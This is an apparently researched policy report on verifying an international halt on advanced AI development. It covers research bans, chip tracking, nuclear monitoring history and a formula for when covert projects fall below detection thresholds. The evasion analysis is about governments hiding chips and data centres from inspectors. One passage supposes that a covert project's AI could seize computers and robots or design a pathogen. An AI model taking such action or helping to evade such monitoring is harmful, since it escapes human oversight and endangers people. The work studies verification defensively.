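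Plan A protects against leaks mainly by reducing the number of discoveries made. If regulators slowed open algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, full publication would give a covert project a 40-fold gain over ten years. That is less than it would gain from redacted reports with no slowdown. To reduce the gain to fivefold, the level that confinement achieves, regulators would have to hold open progress to about 1.26-fold a year.

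Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, later described how regulators might slow capabilities research by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives an example in which a company cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. They argue that auditors could verify such figures to within about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat, but only with more safeguards than simple disclosure provides. A limit on the share would not hold research down for long by itself. If a company's total compute doubled every seven months, as the capacity of the largest data centre has been doing, then after a year 20 percent of its compute would be about as much as 66 percent was at the start. Barnett's results also suggest that many useful experiments would fit within the 20 percent.

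Critics doubt that publication would remove the incentive to make discoveries. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A pointed out that Google published the transformer freely and that rivals built companies on it. Another thought that being first would still be an advantage, and worried that people could apply new techniques to models whose weights are already public. The first objection is strong, because algorithms improved quickly during years when most researchers published openly. But Plan A would also limit the pace of research directly, and no such limits existed in those years.

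A research ban therefore gives a covert project less to learn from, but makes legal research harder for outsiders to see. Publication would make violations in declared data centres easier to notice, though it would also speed up the fall in the compute that an undeclared data centre needs.

### Halting chip production

Halting chip production would fix the number of chips in the world, so the hidden share could only shrink unless someone diverted chips from declared sites or built a secret factory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead let factories keep making AI chips wherever inspectors could follow each one to a monitored site, and require them to stop elsewhere. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual output at a level that let owners replace ageing chips and expand a little. Scher and colleagues would consider a complete halt if tracking proved infeasible.

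Under either arrangement, most of the searching happens at the start. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks. They expect sites of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find and are unsure about sites of 1,000. An agreement could instead set earlier deadlines for bigger sites. This would suit inspectors who were still building up their search effort, but it would give governments more time to hide the smaller sites.

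After that, inspectors mainly have to stop declared chips from disappearing. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip and an updated register every 90 days. It also treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify that it has been destroyed. Without this rule, an owner could report a diverted chip as scrap.

The hidden stock of chips could still be large at the start of an agreement, as the smuggling estimate cited by Tavenner suggests. The danger from that stock ten years later would depend partly on how many of the chips still worked.

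### How long hidden chips would last

In the discussion of Plan A, one participant suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a covert project that could not replace them. That figure looks more like the time before owners upgrade than the physical life of a chip, since developers have trained frontier models on a given chip for roughly four years. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in December 2025. Both facts reflect owners' decisions about when to upgrade, so they don't show how long chips last before failing.

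Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3 has better evidence on failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. That is 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. The rate of permanent failure may be lower, because a fault that stops a training run does not always destroy the chip. The rate may also rise with age, and those chips were fairly new. Even the oldest H100s have been in use for only about four years, so nobody knows how many will work after ten.

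The table compares a constant 9 percent with two readings of the five-year claim. The last column gives the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency needed to offset the lost chips.

| Assumption | Yearly failures | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | Algorithmic gain that offsets the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's H100s | 9% | 62% | 39% | 1.10-fold a year |
| Half fail within five years | 13% | 50% | 25% | 1.15-fold a year |
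| Four-fifths fail within five years | 28% | 20% | 4% | 1.38-fold a year |

Even the most pessimistic row falls short of the 1.6-fold yearly gain measured in small experiments. If algorithms improve that fast, a covert project can do more each year even though fewer of its chips still work. Chip ageing outweighs algorithmic progress only when that progress has almost stopped, as it might under a well-enforced research ban. At Meta's failure rate, a covert project that improved its algorithms by less than 10 percent a year would get weaker over time. A production halt is therefore much more effective alongside a research ban than on its own.

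### Dismantling the supply chain

Some people would go further and get rid of the chips and the factories. Krueger (2026), in *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*, argues that governments could do this with less surveillance than other plans require, because the advanced chip industry depends on so few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries. Governments would buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unaccounted-for chips. They might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, but not the whole population. Krueger warns that the plan gets less effective with every year of delay, as more chips circulate and more countries learn to make them, and that any collection effort will miss some chips.

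Scher and colleagues also considered this option, mainly because of the risk of open violations. A country that left the treaty while data centres and factories still existed might build a superintelligence before others could intervene. If they had been eliminated, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor the chips.

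Dismantling would both hurt and help a covert project. The project could not replace chips that failed, but its remaining chips would make up a larger share of the world's computing power. This is why one of Plan A's authors worried more about 100,000 secret chips after dismantling than under Plan A. Such a cluster might run the most powerful AI project in the world, and other countries would have little AI of their own to respond with.

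At the author's hypothetical rates of progress, algorithms would become 10 to 100 times as efficient over ten years. If the project lost 9 percent of its chips each year, it would have 39,000 left by then, but they could do the work of 390,000 to 3.9 million chips running the original algorithms. The project would have become more capable while everyone else made no progress.

The participant who raised the five-year lifetime disagreed, because a clever AI is not enough to overpower other countries. Under Plan A, a covert project with a superior AI could try to seize part of a vast existing stock of computers and robots. In a dismantled world, it would first have to build its own, and other governments could bomb the sites. The participant also put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70 percent, and doubted that either the United States or China would start one, since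 both would have dismantled a whole industry out of fear of AI.

Someone else replied that fear does not remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power over the other by secretly exceeding it. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

The two sides partly measure different things. Dismantling does not reduce the compute that a covert project needs for a given capability, and it makes a large hidden stock harder to sustain. However, the first project to reach a dangerous capability would face no comparable AI. How much that matters depends on whether the AI could do decisive harm from its own data centre, for example by designing a pathogen, or would first need factories and weapons that other countries could see.

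## How detection kept pace, or failed to, in nuclear arms control

Monitoring can also improve, so the detection floor may fall along with the compute that covert research requires. Nuclear arms control has the longest record of rival governments searching for each other's hidden work. Since 1958, the smallest underground nuclear test that outsiders can identify has shrunk by a factor of about 40, but uranium enrichment plants have become so small and ordinary that they are now very hard to find.

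### The dispute over inspections

A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. A deeply buried test may release none, which leaves seismic waves as the main evidence, and earthquakes produce those too. American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to police a complete ban on testing. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada the year before. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.)

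According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Western delegates thought existing seismographs could detect and identify 90 percent of explosions of 20 kilotons or more, but only 5 percent of those of 1 kiloton or more. They expected a new worldwide network of 160 to 170 stations to lower the 90 percent threshold to 5 kilotons.

After further American tests, the US delegation said in January 1959 that the proposed network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a 5-kiloton explosion. Theorists calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300, although a government panel estimated a factor closer to ten.

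The United States wanted more inspections when there were more events that seismologists could not identify. In 1961 it had asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Soviet government suspected that inspectors would spy. An American who took part in the talks recalled, in an account published by the diplomatic history archive ADST (2016), that his side would accept no plan without inspections.

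Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a Soviet diplomat complaining that Washington still tied its number to the count of unidentified seismic events. The two accounts are compatible, because seismologists could estimate how many events would be ambiguous but not what share of them inspectors had to visit. In 1960 the United States had proposed 30 percent, which it thought was enough to deter cheating.

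The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### How far the seismic floor has fallen

The experts had been too pessimistic about detection. By the early 1970s, it was clear that roughly zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year were indistinguishable to seismologists from a 5-kiloton explosion. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated the strength of an explosion's signal. In 1960, US experts thought that a seismic magnitude of 4.75 meant a test of about 20 kilotons, but at the main Soviet test site it meant about 2.5 kilotons.

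Seismologists also found a better way to identify explosions, by comparing waves that pass through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva.

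The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives more recent figures. The late-1960s figures below are yields at the Soviet and Nevada test sites, converted from a seismic magnitude of 4.5.

| Date | Monitoring | Smallest explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations, identifying 90% (estimate at the time) | 20 kilotons |
| Late 1960s | Worldwide network of standard seismographs | About 1 to 5 kilotons |
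| 2007 | International network, detecting 90% anywhere in the world | 0.22 to 0.56 kilotons |
| 2012 | Stations within 1,600 km of places of interest | About 0.02 kilotons |
| 2026 | International network, official figure | About 0.5 kilotons |

The smallest nuclear test that seismic monitoring could detect fell from 20 kilotons to 0.5 over 68 years, an improvement of less than 6 percent a year. Using the regional figure of 0.02 kilotons, the improvement was about 14 percent a year. Even the slowest estimates of algorithmic progress have the compute requirement falling about 1.6-fold a year. If the size of the smallest detectable data centre fell only as fast as the seismic threshold did, it would fall more slowly than the compute requirement.

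The early gains were faster, though, and followed a large increase in funding. US support for basic seismology rose from about $0.7 million a year before 1960 to the roughly $18 million a government panel had recommended. Many underground tests then gave seismologists real explosions to practise on. Today's estimates of the smallest data centre that satellites can find rest on almost as little evidence as the seismic estimates of 1958, so they could also change quickly if governments paid for proper trials.

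Lowering the detection threshold helps only if it falls below the yield a violator needs to test, and it is doubtful that this ever happened. In 1962 a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze estimated that the proposed monitoring system would detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in a common type of rock. Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with explosions below that level. The National Research Council notes that the established nuclear powers have since maintained their arsenals without test explosions, under a moratorium, and that Russia and China have modernised theirs.

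Governments still argue about events too small for monitoring to detect reliably. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The event had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. An unmuffled explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of about 20 tonnes by the National Research Council's formula for that part of China. China denies the charge. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the international monitoring network, had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were far below its 500-tonne detection level and it could not determine their cause. An outside seismologist quoted by Connecticut Public (2026) could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

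The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 provides for inspections, which might settle whether a suspected test took place, but it has never entered into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Rudaw reports that three of the treaty's four verification mechanisms are therefore dormant and only the monitoring network operates.

### Enrichment plants that stopped standing out

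For decades after the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium mainly in gaseous diffusion plants, which are among the largest roofed buildings in the world. One at Portsmouth, Ohio, had three main buildings of 11 to 13 hectares each. Gas centrifuges later replaced gaseous diffusion. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) estimates that a centrifuge plant of the same capacity needs about a tenth of the power and roof area.

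A secret weapons programme needs less capacity than Portsmouth had. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by the physicist R. Scott Kemp. The wartime American plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, while a centrifuge plant that could supply enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Bernstein's factor of ten is a fairer comparison of the technologies, because Kemp's two plants differ in output. Kemp's example is a better guide to what a secret programme needs, because it describes the least a violator might build.

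Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, found that commercial satellite images could show whether large, old diffusion plants were running. Bernstein examined two thermal images of the Portsmouth diffusion plant, from 1991 and 1994, and in both the main buildings were visibly warmer than their surroundings. But each pixel was 120 metres across, so a centrifuge plant would have filled one pixel at most, and Bernstein judged that detection required about ten. The method therefore worked only for diffusion plants, of which there were about five in the world.

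Commercial thermal satellites now have pixels as small as 3.5 metres, so a building of 1.2 hectares, a tenth the size of a typical diffusion building, would fill nearly 1,000 of them. Image resolution has therefore improved much more than the buildings have shrunk. Small centrifuge plants are still hard to detect, because they have no distinctive shape and use too little electricity to attract attention. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) called detecting a clandestine centrifuge programme "enormously difficult".

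Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, had suggested looking one step earlier, for the plants that make the centrifuges' feed material, because these may release particles into the air. However, Kemp had only limited emissions data and could only roughly estimate a small plant's releases. Chip accounting also looks a step earlier, starting at the factory instead of the finished site.

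### How hidden programmes came to light

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) count four clear clandestine nuclear efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Routine inspections had largely missed Iraq's, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Libya, which is not among the four, gave up its programme in 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts.

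North Korea showed visiting American scientists its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010. Analysts then knew where to look, and 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) used commercial satellite images to follow the plant's construction. The site already had a disused fuel factory with much of the infrastructure an enrichment plant needs.

In these public accounts, informants, trade intelligence and access to the country mattered more than searching satellite images. Intelligence agencies may have known about some of the sites earlier, and a list of discoveries cannot show how many programmes stayed hidden. Even so, the record suggests that a covert AI project too small for satellites to detect could be caught through its staff or suppliers.

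### A simulated race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog point out that detection has tended to improve in jumps, usually after a failure. The discovery in Iraq, for example, led to wider powers for international inspectors. The technologies that help countries build weapons secretly, including AI and 3D printing, improve more steadily because companies develop them for other purposes. Their simulation gives each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, and concealment then grows towards a ceiling of 120:

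P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here *t* is time in years and *g* is the growth rate, which differs across three scenarios of AI progress. The detection score rises either by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7 or, in a "moonshot", by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The probability of catching a secret weapons programme depends on the gap between the detection and concealment scores and never falls below 10 percent. Countries start such programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. In another variant, that rate rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead.

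Allison and Herzog calculate one of the dates below, 6.3 years, and the others follow from their equations.

| AI scenario (nominal doubling time) | Concealment overtakes detection | With moonshot | Undetected attempts in ten years | With moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 6.3 years | 10.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 4.4 years | 7.2 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
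| Transformative (7 months) | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If countries respond to the opportunity, the transformative scenario has 1.44 undetected attempts without the moonshot and 0.90 with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well against slow or moderate progress, but that governments facing very fast progress would do better to restrict the enabling technology or reduce countries' reasons for wanting the bomb.

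Without the opportunistic response, the simulated risk depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. After that, each year adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 attempts per year times a 90 percent chance of escaping detection). The risk in the limited scenario is near zero partly because the simulation ends at ten years, about four months before concealment takes the lead.

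The scores are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast. The model still illustrates that a given improvement in detection adds less time when the other side progresses faster. The moonshot adds four years in the limited scenario and four months in the transformative one. For AI research, being able to detect sites a tenth as large would give monitors almost five more years if the compute required fell 1.6-fold a year, but only about two if it fell threefold.

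### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

Nuclear monitors can look for signs that almost nothing except nuclear activity produces. Some underground tests leak radioactive xenon, which can confirm that a suspicious tremor came from a nuclear explosion. MIT News describes a proposed network of sensors that would detect a chemical bond characteristic of enrichment work and narrow the search to a few buildings. A data centre gives off only heat and noise, as many other buildings do, and neither shows whether its chips are training AI.

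The supply of AI chips is easier to monitor than the supply of centrifuges. According to the abstract of Kemp's 2014 article, reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, nearly every country could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so it is feasible to keep track of them, at least those made after an agreement begins.

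Timing also favours AI monitors. An underground nuclear test is over in seconds, whereas a covert AI project would probably have to run its chips for months, giving monitors many chances to notice it. But the compute needed for AI is falling much faster than the size of enrichment plants did. Centrifuges made those plants about ten times smaller for the same output. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute requirement falls tenfold in just over two years and then keeps falling. A bomb needs a minimum amount of nuclear material, but nobody knows whether dangerous AI needs a comparable minimum of compute.

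*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) applies the nuclear record mainly to AI development that uses thousands of chips. The comparison is most useful at that scale, where inspectors have large facilities to visit. It is less useful for projects that use barely enough compute to be detected.

Daley thinks the nuclear analogy holds for methods of verification but not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity and could destroy each other anyway. If an AI lead could become permanent, the leader would have less reason to accept monitoring. Daley adds that better monitoring can expose more secrets, so governments may be less willing to allow techniques that can detect research using less compute.

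In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case. They argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The test-ban dispute supports them, since exaggerated fears that tests could be muffled or mistaken for earthquakes helped prevent a complete ban, which might have stopped hundreds of later tests.

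Panda and McKeon also acknowledge that governments find it harder to set aside worst cases when the consequences are greater. A rival that hid one small nuclear test in the 1960s would have gained some extra weapons data. One undetected AI project could matter far more under a halt, because no open project would be advancing to stay ahead of it. Governments could more easily follow Panda and McKeon's advice under an agreement that lets monitored development continue.

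## Calculating a crossover date and testing it

A crossover date depends on how far the compute requirement is above the detection floor today and how fast that gap closes. If the requirement and the floor each change at a constant yearly rate, a short formula gives the date, but some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

### The formula

Let *R* be the requirement and *F* the detection floor, both in megawatts today. Each year, better algorithms divide the compute a project needs by *a*, and better chips divide the power needed for that compute by *h*. Better monitoring divides the size of the smallest site that inspectors can find by *d*, so *d* = 1 means that monitoring does not improve. After *t* years,

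requirement = *R* ÷ (*a* × *h*)^*t*

floor = *F* ÷ *d*^*t*

The crossover comes when the two are equal. Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*R* ÷ *F*) ÷ (ln *a* + ln *h* − ln *d*)

The numerator measures today's gap, and the denominator measures how fast it closes. If *R* is 500 megawatts and *F* is 10 megawatts, the requirement is 50 times the floor and has to halve about 5.6 times to reach it. With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.6, the requirement falls by a factor of 4.8 each year, or by half every 5.3 months, so the crossover is about 30 months away.

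If *d* equals *a* × *h*, the floor falls as fast as the requirement, so the gap never closes and the formula divides by zero. If *d* is larger than *a* × *h*, the gap widens and the formula gives a negative number. A negative number can also mean that the requirement was already below the floor and the crossover is in the past. A forecaster therefore has to check whether *R* is above *F* before interpreting the result.

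*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses most of these inputs but does not calculate a crossover date. It says that determining how small a site inspectors would have to monitor is infeasible with current information.

### Worked cases

The cases below are illustrations, and no study has established a requirement of 500 megawatts. That much power would run about 600,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as new ones in late 2026.

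| Case | *R* (MW) | *F* (MW) | *a* | *h* | *d* | Years to crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress in algorithms and chips | 500 | 10 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The same, with the measured rate for chips | 500 | 10 | 3 | 1.34 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Fast progress, with better detection | 500 | 10 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| No new chips | 500 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Possible rates under an agreement | 500 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 8.4 |
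| Slow algorithms, no new chips | 500 | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Smaller requirement, higher floor | 100 | 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

The threefold rate for algorithms comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). The 1.6 for chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the 1.34 from Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer data. The rates under an agreement come from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which took them from earlier work by Rahman. The 1.06 is for price-performance, so it only stands in for performance per watt. The 1.5 for detection is an optimistic assumption, since the ability to detect small nuclear tests improved by only 6 to 14 percent a year.

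The 10-megawatt floor is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for sites that nobody hides. The last row uses 100 megawatts, the top of the range in which they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site. If the research also needs 100 megawatts, the crossover has already happened, and inspectors could not rely on building size to find a covert project.

Parshall estimates that finishing a 10^27 FLOP training run in two years would take about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts. This is the smallest run that the two loosest treaty proposals would prohibit. With a 10-megawatt detection floor and the rates under an agreement, the crossover would come in 2.5 years. The crossover has already passed for the 10^24 FLOP runs that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, because 1,000 H100-equivalents drawing about a megawatt could finish one in about 15 days. Their treaty therefore has to rely more on counting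 chips than on searching for buildings.

In an older projection, CNAS used dollars instead of megawatts and expected the cost of training a model of fixed capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold gap closes in 2.8 years, as in the second row of the table. This match is expected because the dollars and watts needed for each unit of compute have fallen roughly together.

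### Which inputs move the date most

The next table starts from the 2.8-year case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Years to crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, *a* | 1.6 to 20 | 5.1 to 1.2 |
| Performance per watt, *h* | 1 to 1.6 | 3.6 to 2.5 |
| Detection, *d* | 1 to 1.5 | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| Requirement, *R* | 50 to 5,000 MW | 1.2 to 4.5 |
| Floor, *F* | 100 to 1 MW | 1.2 to 4.5 |

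The crossover date depends least on the rate of chip improvement, which has the best evidence behind it. It depends much more on the rate of algorithmic progress, the compute requirement and the detection floor. The slowest published estimates of algorithmic progress put the crossover about four years later than Scher's twentyfold rate does.

An error in *R* or *F* matters more when progress is slow. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 1.7 years in the 2.8-year case but by five years at the rates under an agreement. The range for *R* in the table may also be too narrow, because the training runs that different proposals would prohibit vary by a factor of 1,000.

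The detection floor could be far below 1 megawatt in a country that lets inspectors use its electricity records. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts at the meter, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American homes. Inspectors could recognize the chips by their steady load, which engineers measure with the load factor, or average consumption divided by peak consumption. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains day and night has one close to 1.

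Parshall looked at buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts. In a sample of real meters, 6 out of 796 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model of the national building stock, about 8 out of 492,000 did. If either share held for all 492,000 buildings, inspectors would have between 8 and 3,700 to visit. Even the upper end is far more manageable than Koopmanschap and Barten implied when they compared a 100-kilowatt site with millions of ordinary customers.

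Utilities have already found loads this small. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at as many as 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Lowering the detection floor to 26 kilowatts extends the 2.8-year case to 7.1 years. But Parshall's result depends on trustworthy grid and meter data, excludes sites that generate their own power, and applies directly only to a site with its own meter. The 26-kilowatt floor is therefore reasonable for a private group in a country that cooperates with inspectors. A government hiding its own project would control the records, so the 10-megawatt floor for satellite detection is a better guide in that case. A forecast should therefore give a separate crossover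 date for each kind of violator.

The formula also shows how slow progress must be for an agreement to last. If the gap is fiftyfold and detection does not improve, the crossover is at least 10 years away only if the compute requirement falls no faster than 1.48-fold a year. The limit is 1.22-fold a year for 20 years and 1.14-fold for 30. An agreement would therefore last Astral Codex Ten's "few decades" only if progress were much slower than anyone has measured, or if the gap were far larger than fiftyfold.

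Baker and colleagues suggest delaying the crossover with rules on making and acquiring AI hardware, and perhaps on algorithmic experiments that use a lot of compute. These rules would lower *h* and *a* in the formula. The researchers consider this option costly.

### Ranges instead of a single date

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because all the inputs could be wrong at once. Forecasters usually address this with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a range of values with probabilities, and a computer picks a value for each at random and calculates the date. After thousands of repetitions, they can report how often each date came up. *R* and *F* could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so their ranges should make a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally likely.

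A small version of the calculation can be done by hand. In this example, *R* could be 50, 500 or 5,000 megawatts, *F* could be 1, 10 or 100 megawatts, and *a* could be 1.6, 3 or 10. Each middle value has a 50 percent chance and each of the others has a 25 percent chance, while *h* stays at 1.34 and *d* at 1. The ratio of *R* to *F* then has five possible values.

| | *R* ÷ *F* = 0.5 (6% chance) | 5 (25%) | 50 (38%) | 500 (25%) | 5,000 (6%) |
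|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.6 (25%) | Already passed | 2.1 years | 5.1 years | 8.1 years | 11.2 years |
| *a* = 3 (50%) | Already passed | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 4.5 years | 6.1 years |
| *a* = 10 (25%) | Already passed | 0.6 years | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |

The median time to the crossover is 2.8 years, and the middle 80 percent of outcomes run from 0.6 to 6.1 years. There is a 6 percent chance that the crossover has already passed and an 80 percent chance that it comes within five years. The input probabilities are invented, so these results show only how much modest uncertainty about three inputs can widen the range of crossover dates.

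A forecast should also allow for the possibility that the crossover never happens, for example because a research ban works. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the median in this example stays at 2.8 years, but the upper end of the 80 percent range becomes "never". The average time to crossover is then infinite, so forecasters should report the median and other percentiles.

Allison and Herzog presented several scenarios in their model of secret nuclear programmes, rather than a single probability forecast, because they thought analysts lacked the data to assign probabilities with confidence. A crossover forecast could combine the two approaches by giving a separate probability distribution for the date under each kind of agreement. Readers could then see how much of the uncertainty is about policy and how much is about technology.

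### Counting hardware gains twice

Counting better chips twice, as a smaller requirement and as a higher floor, makes the crossover date too early. The mistake is easiest to make when *R* is in megawatts and *F* is in chips. Suppose a forecaster lets the requirement fall by a factor of *a* × *h* each year and the floor rise by a factor of *h*, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 16,000 after a year. The forecaster then converts the floor back into megawatts at today's one kilowatt per chip. The denominator becomes ln *a* + 2 ln *h*, and with *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.6 the crossover comes after 1.9 years instead of 2.5.

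Leaving hardware out causes the opposite error. A forecaster who measures both quantities in H100-equivalents but forgets that the floor rises gets 3.6 years, about a year too late. The correct calculation gives 2.5 years in either unit.

### Inputs that move together

A simulation that draws each input independently will produce combinations that rarely occur. An agreement that restrains AI research would probably slow both algorithms and chips. If it works, the rates might be 1.5 for algorithms and 1.06 for chips, which gives 8.4 years. If it fails, they might stay at 3 and 1.34, which gives 2.8 years. Independent draws would add cases where only chips slow, which gives 3.4 years, or only algorithms do, which gives 5.6. These mixed cases should be less common than the other two.

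The requirement itself depends on the growth rates. Parshall uses the rule that the longest training run worth starting is one year divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates (as logarithms) of hardware, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a run took longer, a project that started later with better methods would overtake it. The limit is about 4.5 months at today's rates and about two years at the rates under an agreement.

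A slowdown therefore gives a covert project a reason to run fewer chips for longer. If a 4.5-month run requires 500 megawatts, the same computation spread over two years requires about 93 megawatts. At the rates under an agreement, the crossover then comes after 4.8 years instead of 8.4. Slower progress still delays the crossover, but by much less than the formula gives when *R* stays fixed.

Detection might also be linked to algorithms, because AI that speeds up research could help analysts search satellite images. If so, a high *a* would tend to come with a high *d*, making the earliest dates in the distribution less likely.

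### Rates that change

Neither algorithms nor monitoring improves at a steady pace. A single discovery that cut the compute requirement tenfold would bring the crossover forward by 1.7 years in the 2.8-year case. Developers can also make a model more capable without more training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives two examples, letting a model do more computation on each answer and distilling it from a stronger model. A forecast that uses one value of *a* for training leaves out these gains and the chips needed for the extra computation per answer.

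When the rates change, the forecaster can add up the progress in each period. Suppose *R* is 500 megawatts and *F* is 10 megawatts today, and the requirement falls 4.02-fold a year until an agreement starts and 1.59-fold a year afterwards. The crossover comes 8.4 years after the agreement starts if it starts now, but only 2.4 years after it starts if it is delayed by two years. Each year of delay closes as much of the gap between *R* and *F* as three years under the agreement.

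Detection tends to improve in jumps, and averaging these into a yearly rate can hide a dangerous period. Suppose monitoring stays the same for four years and then becomes ten times as sensitive, lowering the floor from 10 megawatts to 1. Averaged over the four years, this is a 1.78-fold improvement a year, and the formula puts the crossover at 4.8 years. But the requirement would fall below the old floor after 2.8 years. Inspectors could not find a minimal project for the next 14 months, would regain the ability at the end of year four, and would lose it again about six months later.

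In Allison and Herzog's simulation, too, when secret programmes are getting easier quickly, a detection upgrade reduces the risk more if it comes two years earlier than if it is twice as large.

### A floor that declines gradually

The formula assumes that inspectors find every site above the floor and miss every site below it, but the probability of detection falls gradually as sites get smaller. Suppose inspectors would find 90 percent of sites at 10 megawatts and 10 percent at 1 megawatt, with an S-shaped curve between them. At the fast rates of the 2.8-year case, the power requirement would fall from 10 megawatts to 1 in 1.7 years. At the rates under an agreement, the same fall would take five years, and a single crossover date would describe that period poorly.

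The crossover date also depends on what detection rate counts as reliable. On the same curve, inspectors find half of sites of about 3.2 megawatts. Using that size as the floor instead of 10 megawatts makes the crossover 10 months later at the fast rates and 2.5 years later at the slow ones.

Parshall cites a result from the theory of inspections that could guide the choice. A rational government cheats only if

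probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, but a 90 percent chance is needed if the gain is nine times the penalty. Deterring a government that expects decisive power from superintelligence would therefore require near-certain detection. Larger sites are easier to detect, so the floor would have to be set at a larger site, which makes the crossover earlier.

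Repeated searches would help only partly. Two independent searches that each find a site half the time would together find it 75 percent of the time. But searches in successive years are probably not independent, because a building that looks ordinary in one year's images will probably look ordinary in the next year's too.

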